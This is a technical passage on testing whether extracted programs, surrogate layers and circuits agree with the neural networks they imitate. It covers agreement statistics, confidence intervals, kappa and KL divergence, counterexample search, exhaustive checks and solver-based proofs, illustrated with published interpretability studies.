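When an output is several tokens long, the tester also has to decide what text the program and the model read before choosing each token. Both can read the same text at every position, regardless of what they chose earlier, so a disagreement affects only one position. Alternatively, each can continue from its own earlier outputs. A disagreement then changes the input at every later position, so later differences may only be consequences of the first.

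If the program and the model always choose their top token, they receive identical text until their choices first differ. Their free continuations therefore match for the first $n$ tokens if and only if the program agrees with the model at each of the first $n$ positions of the model's own continuation. A tester can find the share of identical continuations by running the program over text that the model has generated. Agreement on human-written text may be quite different, because the model's own text may be more predictable.

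### How much a sample can show

Measured agreement is an estimate of the agreement over the whole distribution of inputs. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true value. If the measured rate is $\hat A$ on $n$ independent inputs, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat A + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 990 agreements in 1,000, it runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat A \pm z\sqrt{\hat A(1-\hat A)/n}$, gives a similar answer here, but its width shrinks to zero when there are no disagreements, as if a perfect score on ten inputs proved perfect agreement.

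A perfect score has a simple analysis of its own. If the true rate of disagreement is $d$, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ inputs is $(1-d)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $d$ gives

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the program and the model agree on all 256 test inputs, the true disagreement rate may still be as high as about 1.2%. A program that differs from the model on one input in 86 would show no disagreement in one such test out of twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with no disagreements.

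These formulas assume independent inputs. Fifty positions in one string are not fifty independent tests, because whatever makes the program disagree with the model at one position often affects neighbouring positions too, so it is safer to treat the whole string as the unit. A tester can resample whole strings from the original sample, with replacement, and recompute the per-token agreement. After repeating this a few thousand times, the tester reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This range applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, even if it is narrow. The program could fail on every input of a kind that appears once in a million draws without affecting the estimate.

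### Single tokens and whole outputs

The program and the model can agree on whole outputs much less often than on individual tokens. If they agree on a fraction $a$ of tokens and their disagreements are independent, they agree on a fraction $a^L$ of outputs that are $L$ tokens long. For example, with 99% agreement per token, about 82% of 20-token outputs match fully.

Disagreements may not be independent, but their average number still limits the result. An average output of 20 tokens contains $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$ disagreements. If no output contains more than one, then 20% of outputs have a mismatch. If the disagreements all fall in the same outputs and fill them completely, only 1% do. In general:

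$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - L(1-a)\big) \;\le\; \text{share of outputs that match fully} \;\le\; a$$

which here means between 80% and 99%.

Lee and colleagues show how large the gap between per-token and whole-output scores can get. They trained 240 Transformer Programs for each of nine tasks and selected the best one for each task. The table gives the share of output tokens and the share of whole outputs that each selected network got right. Both shares measure accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to agreement with a model.

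| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Count the values that occur equally often | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% |
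| Add, with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |

The frequency-ranking network gets five out of six rankings wrong, even though its token accuracy makes it look usable. A single wrong digit also makes a sum wrong. One of the later addition programs gives 31 instead of 41 for 19 + 22, which gets half of the digits right.

The network's errors are also often far from independent. In the addition task, it gets 75.12% of positions right, and each input has at most six positions, with one output each. Independent errors would therefore leave at least $0.7512^6$, or 18%, of answers fully correct. Only 2.73% are, which means that the errors are spread thinly over nearly all the answers. In the task of checking two types of brackets, the network labels each of 15 positions as balanced, incomplete or invalid so far. Independent errors would leave 90.7% of strings fully correct, but 95.75%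 are, so the errors cluster. This is probably because a string that has become invalid stays invalid, so a network that misses the violation is likely to mislabel several positions in a row.

When outputs differ in length, an average over tokens gives long outputs more weight than short ones. A program that matches every short output but fails on every token of the long ones can therefore score higher per output than per token. It is best to report both measures, broken down by output length.

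### Agreement that a trivial program would get

If a model gives one answer 95% of the time, a program that always gives that answer agrees with the model on 95% of inputs. The first comparison for any agreement rate is therefore the majority baseline, the share of inputs on which the model gives its most common output.

Suppose a model labels 50 of 1,000 messages as spam and the other 950 as not spam. The table compares three programs with it.

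| Program | Agreement | Agreement where the model says "spam" | Agreement where the model says "not spam" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags a message | 95.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flags 25 of the model's 50 and 25 others | 95.0% | 50% | 97.4% | 0.47 |
| Flags 40 of the model's 50 and 20 others | 97.0% | 80% | 97.9% | 0.71 |

Overall agreement is the same for a program that never detects spam and one that finds half of what the model flags. Per-class agreement, which is calculated separately for each output of the model, shows the difference at once. Cohen's kappa combines the classes into one number:

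$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p^M_c\, p^P_c$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p^M_c$ and $p^P_c$ are the shares of inputs on which the model and the program give output $c$. The quantity $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both kept these shares but gave their outputs independently. The second program and the model each flag 5% of messages, so $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ and $\kappa = (0.95 - 0.905)/0.095 = 0.47$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

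Kappa appears in the rule-extraction literature, though not always as a measure of agreement with the network. *Discovering Stock Price Prediction Rules of Bombay Stock Exchange* (2013) lists it beside fidelity but computes it from the true classes. Replacing those classes with the model's outputs gives the version above. *Interpreting Deep Learning Model Using Rule-based Method* (2020) supplements plain agreement with an F1 score computed against the network's own labels. For the spam class, F1 is twice the number of messages that both systems flag, divided by the sum of the two systems' flags. The three programs score 0, 0.50 and 0.73.

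None of these measures makes up for a lack of examples. The third program's 80% on spam is based on only 50 messages, so its Wilson interval is wide, from 67% to 89%. Kappa also depends on how common each output is, so its values are hard to compare between samples with different proportions of each output.

Kappa doesn't remove the agreement that comes from learning the same task, either. Two accurate models must agree often even if neither is a copy of the other. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train another student by the same procedure from an independent teacher and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. A similar control for an exported program is to retrain the network from a different random seed, export a program from the new network by the same method, and compare both programs with the original network. If the original program agrees with the original network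 on 97% of inputs and the control program agrees on 96.8%, nearly all of this agreement comes from solving the same task. If the control program agrees on only 90%, the seven-point difference is much better evidence that the original program captures something particular to its network.

### What the top choice leaves out

Top-1 agreement depends only on which output scores highest. Suppose the model gives two outputs probabilities of 51% and 49%. A program that gives them 99% and 1% counts as agreeing, although its probabilities are far from the model's. A program that gives them 49% and 51% counts as disagreeing, although its probabilities differ from the model's by only two percentage points.

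KL divergence measures the difference between whole probability distributions. If the model's probabilities are $p_j$ and the program's are $q_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Using natural logarithms, it is 1.57 on this input for the overconfident program and 0.0008 for the program that disagrees with the model. Stanton and colleagues report the average divergence over test inputs alongside top-1 agreement.

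The more important measure depends on how the outputs are used. If only the final label counts, the overconfident program is the better match here. But if a person reviews every case with a top probability under 90%, this one would be reviewed under the model but not under the overconfident program. KL divergence also matters when a language model samples its next token, since the probabilities then determine how often each token appears. If users see a list of the top three outputs, comparing the program's list with the model's is easier to interpret.

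A small KL divergence limits disagreement. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability can differ between the two distributions by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The gap between the model's top two probabilities can therefore shrink by at most twice that amount, so the program must choose the same output whenever the model's top probability leads the next by more than $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If the divergence on an input is 0.02, for example, a lead of more than 20 percentage points guarantees agreement. A low average divergence does not guarantee agreement on every input with that lead, because the average can include a few inputs with very large values.

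KL divergence is poorly suited to programs made of hard rules. A hard rule gives one output a probability of 1 and every other output 0, so the divergence is infinite if the model gives any of those other outputs a nonzero probability. Using KL divergence therefore requires attaching probabilities to the rules, for example based on how often the model gives each output where a rule applies.

For language models, researchers often report the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss on real text. A rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.1 raises perplexity from 20.1 to 22.2, or by about 10.5%. Perplexity measures how well each system predicts the text, so it can show whether the program predicts worse than the model, but not whether the two make the same predictions. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 60% at one position and 20% at the next, and the program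 gives 20% and 60%. Their perplexities over these two positions are equal, although their predictions differ at both.

### Counting identical continuations

A more demanding test for a language model is to replace one of its parts with a surrogate and measure how long the generated text stays the same. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Pythia (410 million). They took 512 snippets from OpenWebText, used the first four words of each as a prompt, and had the original model generate 32 tokens. They then replaced one MLP layer with a surrogate, generated again, and counted how many continuations matched the original for the first $n$ tokens, for each $n$.

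The surrogates were layers rather than short programs. Only a few units in each layer are active at a time, which makes it easier to see what each unit does. The best known are transcoders, wide MLPs that approximate the original layer. Oldfield and colleagues' design, the Mixture of Decoders, selects a few linear transformations from tens of thousands. It preserved the original continuations far better than transcoders or the other alternatives in both models.

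They also print the opening words of the continuations for the first eight prompts. With the Mixture of Decoders, seven of the eight match the original in Pythia and four in GPT-2. With transcoders, three match in Pythia and none in GPT-2. Eight prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show what kind of change ends a match. After a prompt about the Trump administration, Pythia wrote that the Department of Homeland Security had the task of "overseeing immigration enforcement". The version with the Mixture of Decoders added "(DHS)" after the department's name and said its task was protecting Americans. The abbreviation would have ended the match even if every later word had been the same.

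Oldfield and colleagues call the test "rather punishing", since small deviations compound as the text gets longer. If disagreements are independent, 99% agreement per token would leave 72.5% of continuations identical after 32 tokens, and 95% agreement would leave 19%. Conversely, if half of the continuations stay identical for all 32 tokens, agreement per token averages about 97.9%. The test requires deterministic decoding, or the same random numbers in both runs, because a model that samples freely won't reproduce even its own text.

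Looser measures allow for differences in wording. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares teacher and student responses by word overlap and by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. These scores suit long explanations, but two solutions can have nearly the same wording and reach different numerical answers. The paper calls these scores fidelity, although they don't measure top-1 agreement. It also found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between teacher-student agreement and the student's performance, so good performance can't replace a measurement of agreement.

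### Setting a pass mark

The expected agreement depends on how the program was made. Lal and Mithal's full rule lists are built to agree with their networks on every input. An exact translation like this should score 100%, and even one disagreement points to a coding mistake or rounding. Agreement drops below 100% when Lal and Mithal keep only some of the rules. In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) offer a similar choice between a decision tree that reproduces a network exactly and a more compact tree that is partly learned from data.

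A surrogate trained to imitate a model usually doesn't match it perfectly, even when it could. Stanton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, so an exact copy was possible. A small network for handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement with its teacher. A larger one, which sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreed with its teacher far less often, even with extra training images. Those images raised its agreement but lowered its accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than the teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%. A low agreement score for a fitted program may therefore reflect how it was fitted, and doesn't prove that no better program of the same size exists.

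Whether an agreement rate is high enough depends partly on the purpose of the test. Huang and colleagues say they chose their 90% threshold by common sense. That threshold can be reasonable for testing a scientific hypothesis, such as the claim that a network works by counting characters. A three-line program that predicts 90% of the network's decisions captures much of what the network does, and the disagreements show where to look next. But 90% agreement would mean little if always choosing the most common output matched 88% of the decisions, or if a program from an independently trained network did just as well.

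When a program replaces the model, every disagreement changes a decision. If the model makes 10,000 decisions a day, a program with 90% agreement changes 1,000 of them, and one with 99.9% agreement changes ten. If each case takes five decisions in a row, 90% agreement on each decision leaves 59% of cases unchanged, assuming disagreements are independent. Some changes do more harm than others. A program that replaces a spam filter might need 99.9% agreement on messages the filter lets through and much less on those it blocks, so each class needs its own minimum agreement rate.

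The lower end of the confidence interval for agreement, not just the measured score, should meet the required threshold. A program that agrees with the model on 450 of 500 inputs scores exactly 90%, but its Wilson interval runs from 87.1% to 92.3%. Even if the two never disagree, it takes 29 inputs to show with 95% confidence that agreement is at least 90%, 299 inputs for 99%, and 2,995 for 99.9%.

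Testing many candidate programs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A program with a true agreement of 89% has about a one in four chance of scoring at least 90% on 500 inputs. If someone tries twenty such programs and keeps one that passes, its score is probably inflated by luck. Testing the chosen program again on fresh inputs gives an estimate without this bias.

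## Searching for inputs on which the program and the model disagree

A random sample can estimate how often a program and a model disagree, but a sample of ordinary size will usually miss a disagreement that occurs on one input in ten thousand. To find one, a tester can draw fresh samples, target suspicious inputs, test every input, or use a solver, which searches for such an input by reasoning about formulas. Testing every input and using a solver can also prove that no disagreement exists, but only within a declared domain.

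### A failure that random tests missed

Lee and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on a histogram task, in which the program labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. For [1, 5, 1, 2], the right answer is [2, 1, 2, 1]. The lists contained one to seven values, each between 0 and 5. One extracted program got every list in its sampled test set right, but when given a list of seven 4s, it output 6 at every position instead of 7.

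The code shows that the program counts the seven 4s correctly, but that its classifier can output only the labels 1 to 6. Those labels came from the training data, and no training example had a 7 in its answer. Such examples are rare, since only one in 46,656 random lists of seven values consists of one repeated value. Without a label for 7, the program must also fail on seven copies of any other value, so it is wrong on at least six inputs.

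Lee and colleagues then ran every possible list through a separate network of the same size, trained from a different seed. It failed on 42 of the 335,922 lists, or about one in 8,000. All 42 contained a value that occurs six or seven times. This network already had the label 6, so a missing label explains only the six lists that needed a 7. If a tester draws 1,000 lists uniformly at random, the chance that at least one of them is a failure is

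$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{42}{335{,}922}\Big)^{1000} \approx 0.12$$

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 24,000 draws.

Both of these results compare a system with the task, not with another system. They don't show that an extracted program disagrees with its own network, because an exact extraction outputs the same wrong answers. To test a program $P$ against a model $M$, the tester runs the same search but replaces the correct answer $T(x)$ with the model's output:

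$$\text{against the task: find } x \text{ with } P(x) \ne T(x)$$

$$\text{against the model: find } x \text{ with } P(x) \ne M(x)$$

The two searches can give opposite results. A hand-written program that counts correctly makes no errors on the task, but it disagrees with the second network on the 42 lists the network gets wrong.

### Fresh test sets, used once

Fresh inputs remove the bias that comes from choosing a program by its test score, but only the first time someone uses them. Somani therefore tested on each set of fresh prompts only once when looking for circuits in his GPT-2-sized model. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that still makes the required decisions when everything outside it contributes zero. The model had to choose between a single and a double quote to close a quotation in one task, and between a square and a curly bracket to close a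 bracket in the other. Each decision depended only on the logits of the two candidate tokens.

Somani's pilot test was flawed because its 128 prompts were 16 templates, each repeated eight times. Passing 128 independent prompts would have shown with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 2.3%, but passing 16 shows only that it is below about 17%.

He then ran three rounds. In each, he chose the circuits using every prompt he had already looked at, including the test prompts from earlier rounds, and then tested the circuits once on new prompts.

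| Round | Prompts used for choosing | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit passed | Bracket circuit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

In round A, the bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to choose it, and its nine failures were all on the fresh set. Before round C, Somani changed the selection rule to give the smallest margin priority over the number of connections. The new bracket circuit passed all 512 fresh prompts, but it had 340 connections and used all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it did little to locate the behaviour. The quote circuit had only 17 connections and failed on one prompt, which needed a double quote.

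The perfect scores in rounds A and B are weak evidence about failures this rare. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 has a 61% chance of passing all 256 prompts in a fresh sample. Even 512 passes out of 512 are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.6%.

Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Somani concludes that the circuits differ in size because of how the network distributes the two behaviours across its components, not because one task is harder. That is reasonable, but he studied one trained network, and another training run might spread quote handling across more components and concentrate bracket handling in fewer.

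### Aiming at likely disagreements

Knowing something about how a system fails makes the search much more efficient. Only 222 of the histogram lists contain a value that occurs six or seven times, and these include all 42 failures of the separate network. Ten random draws from those 222 lists would find a failure about 88% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for ten draws from the full domain.

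Inputs worth trying include the shortest and longest ones allowed, repeated values, ties, rare outputs, and cases where the model's top two logits are close. Several other programs that Lee and colleagues extracted fail on such inputs. A sorting program turned six copies of 3 into a 1 followed by five 3s. A program for reversing lists turned [3, 1, 3] into [3, 3, 3], when it should have left the list unchanged. An addition program gave 107 for 9 + 99.

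Counterexamples also help with retraining, but a repair can introduce new failures. After Lee and colleagues added more lists with high counts to the histogram training data, all five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 lists. In sorting, the same approach fixed the failures on lists of six identical values, but the average number of failures over all 19,530 possible lists rose from 11 to about 48. A test on only the repaired cases would have missed this, so testers should search the whole domain again after every repair.

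Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) automated this kind of search in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each symbol. The program they extracted was a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and symbol, and a decision to accept or reject the string at the end.

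They built the automaton with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses two types of query. A membership query returns the network's decision on one string, which only requires running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies the method to transformers, calls equivalence queries to a neural network "generally intractable".

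Weiss and colleagues approximated L*'s equivalence queries. They divided the network's possible states into a few regions and treated each region as one state, which gave them a second automaton. When the two automata classified a string differently, they ran the network on it. If the automaton from L* disagreed with the network, the string became a counterexample, which L* used to build a better automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued.

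In one experiment, the network had to recognise strings of letters and balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues compared the guided search with answering the equivalence queries by sampling up to 1,000 random strings of each length. With a limit of 400 seconds, the guided search found ten counterexamples and produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested eight deep. Random sampling found two counterexamples, and its automaton reached a depth of two. The automaton from the guided search agreed with the network on 99.98% of the network's training strings, compared with 87.12% for the one from random sampling. One of the ten counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

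Another network recognised simple email addresses and classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. The guided search took less than two seconds to find that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling ran for 400 seconds and found no counterexample beyond the example supplied at the start.

The automaton may still differ from the network when the guided search finds no more disagreements, because the search compares the automaton with an approximation of the network. In one run, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network badly. The method also works poorly when a network's behaviour is complicated. After about three minutes on the email network, it had built a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings.

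Any proposed disagreement needs checking by running both systems on the input. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026), which compares pieces of ordinary code, first checks that the input belongs to the declared domain, then runs both pieces under the same conditions. It confirms a disagreement only if the outputs differ. Otherwise it labels the result "not reproduced" or "inconclusive". Failing to find a disagreement doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

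### Running every input

If the declared domain is small enough, a tester can run the program and the model on every input in it. The result is exact for the versions and numerical precision tested, so it needs no confidence interval.

Checking every input is feasible only for short inputs, because each extra position multiplies the number of inputs by the number of possible values. With six possible values, there are about $4.4 \times 10^{15}$ lists of up to 20 values, and checking a million per second would take 139 years. Language models reach the limit at shorter lengths, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion two-token prompts.

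Testers can reduce the number of inputs to check by declaring a narrow domain, but that domain should still include the inputs that matter. Lee and colleagues checked their program for counting equally common values on every list of up to seven values and found no errors. The network's training data also included lists of eight values, which the check didn't cover.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

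An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that meet all of a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. *Partial Automation of Verification Condition Proving for Reflex Programs (Draft)* (2026) explains that it returns "sat" with suitable values if they exist, and "unsat" if they don't. To test whether two functions are equivalent, the tester adds the condition that their outputs differ. The values returned with "sat" then give an input on which the functions disagree, while "unsat" proves that no such input exists in the domain.

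The tomato network from the first section is small enough to show every step. Suppose someone claims it follows the rule "a red tomato is ripe".

1. Declare the inputs and restrict them to the domain. The variables $x_1, x_2$ (red, yellow) and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ (small, medium, big) are each 0 or 1, with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 1$.
2. Write the network as conditions on the same variables. Its first hidden unit has the weighted sum $s_1 = 4x_1 + x_2 + y_1 + 2y_2 + 2y_3 - 5$. The ReLU becomes a choice between two cases: either $s_1 \ge 0$ and $n_1 = s_1$, or $s_1 < 0$ and $n_1 = 0$. The second unit works the same way.
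3. Write the program as a condition. It outputs "ripe" when $x_1 = 1$.
4. Require the two outputs to differ:

$$(n_1 + n_2 \ge 1) \;\ne\; (x_1 = 1)$$

5. Run the solver. It returns "sat" with $x_1 = 1$ and $y_1 = 1$, which is a small, red tomato.
6. Run both systems on that input. Both weighted sums are 0, so the network outputs "unripe", while the program outputs "ripe". The disagreement is real.

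If the tester corrects the rule to "a red tomato that is not small is ripe", the solver returns "unsat". It can reach this answer without trying the six tomatoes one by one. If $x_1 = 0$, neither weighted sum can be positive, so the network outputs "unripe" for every yellow tomato, and the solver can rule out all three together. A solver is most useful when it can rule out large groups of inputs this way, or when the inputs are real numbers and cannot all be listed.

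When the network has more than two outputs, the tester can make a separate query for each wrong answer. Suppose a rule gives output $c$ whenever an input meets some condition. *Prophecy* (2025) checks a claim of this form against a neural network with one query for every other output $c'$. Each query searches for an input that meets the condition and gives $c'$ a higher logit than $c$. The claim holds if every query returns "unsat". If a query times out, *Prophecy* treats the claim as unproved. The queries also have to follow the tie-breaking rule, because a search for strictly higher logits misses exact ties.

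Lee and colleagues used the solver Z3 to search for errors in their programs. They translated the hard neural model and the task into conditions, one input length at a time, and ran the extracted Python on every counterexample Z3 returned. If the Python gave the right answer, they excluded that input and searched again, up to twenty times. To compare a program with a model instead, a tester would encode the model's output in place of the correct answer.

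An "unsat" result applies only to the conditions given to the solver. For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues' conditions required the program to list every distinct value in order of decreasing count, but omitted the rule for ordering ties. A program could therefore meet every condition and still order ties wrongly.

Solvers can also be slower than brute force. For the task of counting equally common values, Z3 took 5,923 seconds to check all 46,656 lists of six values, which is fewer than eight lists per second. For lists of seven values, it had not finished after eight hours, and Lee and colleagues ran the Python program on all 279,936 lists instead.

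Attention makes this harder because it multiplies queries by keys, and both are unknown. Somani found that direct encodings of full-size attention heads, which work with vectors of 768 numbers, were intractable, but he could encode the circuits of a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters. For that model's quote task, the encoding needed about 113,000 conditions per connection with one form of normalisation, 66,000 without normalisation, and 31,000 after he also replaced the attention heads with short programs.

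The normalised version also shows why "unknown" must count as a separate result. In one training run, for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, Somani's verifier found no small internal change that altered the decision but could not rule one out. After he retrained the model without normalisation, the verifier settled every input.

### A program refuted despite perfect agreement

Somani also used a solver to test programs for circuits that were too hard to encode. He trained a small ReLU network to imitate the circuit, fitted a short program to a set of examples, and used the solver to search for an input on which the program and the small network disagree. A proof about the small network applies to the circuit only if the two agree throughout the domain, which has to be checked separately.

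For the quote task, the program had 100% agreement on the examples used to fit it, but the solver still found a counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program returned a double quote, while the circuit and its imitation returned a single quote. The program's answer looks correct because the quotation opened with a double quote, but the disagreement counts as a failure because the program was supposed to reproduce the circuit. For the bracket task, the solver found no disagreement anywhere in the domain.

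The quote program came from a limited set of templates. Its failure rules out the explanation Somani proposed, but a program of another form might still match the circuit.

### The circuit verified on 1,280 prompts

Somani's largest proof concerns a quote circuit in a model he had altered to make it verifiable. He started from the version without layer normalisation, replaced the query-key scoring of two attention heads with short programs, and trained only the matrices that determine what those two heads read and write. One of the heads proved unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the other head, and from that head to the logits.

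The declared domain consists of the 768 prompts used to choose circuits in round C and the 512 used to test them. All 1,280 prompts are different, and half need a single quote and half a double quote. Somani also used all of them to build the circuit, so the result gives no evidence about other prompts.

He proved four properties on this domain:

- The circuit chooses the same quote as a symbolic reference program on all 1,280 prompts.
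- Changing the content of a prompt in ways that don't matter to the task leaves the choice the same.
- Removing any one of the three connections changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- Small changes to the final vector of the residual stream cannot change the choice.

The last property involves infinitely many possible changes, so testing examples could not establish it. Let $u_y$ and $u_t$ be the rows of the final matrix that produce the logits of the chosen quote and the other one. If every entry of the final vector changes by at most $\epsilon$, the gap between the logits can shrink by at most $\epsilon \sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|$. The choice is therefore safe as long as $\epsilon$ is smaller than

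$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap between the two logits}}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}$$

This is the certified radius. For example, a gap of 3 and a sum of 150 give a radius of 0.02. The smallest radius on the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515, the median was 0.02261 and the largest was 0.03640. Every choice is therefore guaranteed to stay the same when each entry changes by up to 0.01, the threshold Somani set. That threshold is about 3% of the standard deviation of the entries in the full model's stream near the output, which is about 0.3. The guarantee covers changes to numbers inside the model but not rewording of the prompt.

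The proof needed almost no searching. For a given prompt, the head's program selects fixed positions, and exact arithmetic determines which case of each MLP function applies. The circuit then reduces to two exact fractions, one for each quote. Checking all 1,280 prompts took 66.61 seconds. An earlier method that gave the solver the complete calculation took about 494 seconds to set up a single prompt, so the full set would have taken more than seven days. Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would suffice to compare the choices. The formal method adds the certified radii and avoids rounding in the comparison.

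The proof covers only a circuit in the altered model, and only the choice between two quote tokens, so it doesn't show that the original model closes quotes this way. The rest of the altered model contains another route that makes most of the same choices without the replaced heads. The circuit can also fail on inputs outside the domain, and Somani kept one such counterexample, a synthetic input of at most three tokens. His paper is a single-author preprint, though he has published the code and the record for each prompt, so others can check the result.

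### Agreement on strings of any length

All of these proofs cover either a finite list of inputs or inputs up to a maximum length. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) compares programs on strings of every length. The programs are written in C-RASP, a version of RASP built around counting. For example, a C-RASP program that recognises balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts the string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal.

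Jiang and colleagues translate each C-RASP program into Lustre, a language for systems that process an endless stream of data. A count becomes a variable that starts at zero and increases when the symbol being counted arrives. To compare two programs, they run both on the same stream and use Kind 2, a tool that checks whether a condition always holds in a Lustre program, to check that their decisions match at the end of the string. If the decisions can differ, Kind 2 returns a string on which they do.

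A search procedure uses these counterexamples to find shorter programs. It makes small random edits to a program, looking for a short one that classifies a set of example strings correctly. Kind 2 then compares the program it finds with a reference program. If the two classify a string differently, that string is added to the examples and the search resumes. For balanced brackets, this took 21 rounds, with about 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking.

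Checking every length catches errors that a small test set misses. In a separate experiment without Kind 2, Jiang and colleagues fitted a program to 800 strings labelled by whether their brackets were balanced and nested at most two deep. The program was right on all 200 test strings but wrong on two of the 800 it was fitted to.

A proof of equivalence also depends on the reference program being correct. Jiang and colleagues describe their majority language as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts strings with at most as many a's as b's, so it rejects the string "a", which is in the language described. This may be only a printing error, but a proof that another program matches the printed one would not show that the other program recognises the language described.

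The method is still limited to small programs. With 300 seconds per language, Jiang and colleagues found a verified shorter program for 15 of 18 languages. The failures included the languages of brackets nested at most three deep and at most twelve deep. The method failed on seven of the 18 languages in a harder task, where a program had to fit labelled examples and accept only strings that a reference program also accepts. Both tasks compare one program with another, so checking a program against a trained transformer would first require translating the transformer into C-RASP. The proof would not cover errors in that translation.

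No tool can settle every comparison of this kind. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a C-RASP program accepts at least one string. The proof turns an equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if its letter counts solve the equation. Deciding whether the program accepts at least one string would then decide whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can do this for all such equations. An algorithm that could always compare two programs would solve the same problem, by comparing any program with one that rejects everything.

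No formula based on the size of two C-RASP programs can give a length up to which testing is always enough. With such a formula, one could settle every comparison by checking all strings up to that length, and Yang and colleagues show that no method can settle every comparison, even for programs with only two layers of counting. Tools such as Kind 2 can still succeed on particular pairs, but may run forever on others.

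Real transformers store numbers with a fixed number of digits. For an idealised version of such networks, Yang and colleagues prove that the shortest disagreement has a maximum length, but this maximum can grow exponentially with the size of the program. A small difference in code may affect only long strings. Suppose one program accepts balanced brackets nested up to 1,000 deep and another accepts any depth. They agree on every string of up to 2,001 characters, and the shortest string that separates them has 1,001 opening brackets followed by 1,001 closing ones. Adding one zero to the depth limit makes the shortest disagreement about ten times longer.

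## Measuring how well rules reconstruct one component

Comparing whole systems can show that a program disagrees with a network on 7% of inputs, but not which part of the program is responsible. If the program has a separate surrogate for each attention head and MLP layer, repairing it requires testing those surrogates one at a time. These tests are worth doing even when agreement is high, because errors can cancel. Suppose one surrogate adds 0.5 too much to a logit and a later one adds 0.5 too little. The final logit is right although both surrogates are wrong, and the program may fail on an input where only one of the errors occurs.

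To test one component, the tester runs the target model and records the component's inputs and outputs. The tester then gives the surrogate the same inputs. The reconstruction error is the numerical difference between the surrogate's outputs and the component's.

### Putting a number on the error

Let $y_t$ be the component's output vector at position $t$ and $\hat y_t$ the surrogate's. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all tested positions, the mean squared error is

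$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y_t - y_t\|^2$$

Some researchers also divide by the number of entries in the vector. The MSE depends on the scale of the outputs, so it can't be compared between a layer with large outputs and one with small outputs. Two common measures correct for scale:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y_t - y_t\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y_t\|}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat y_t - y_t\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y_t - \bar y\|^2}$$

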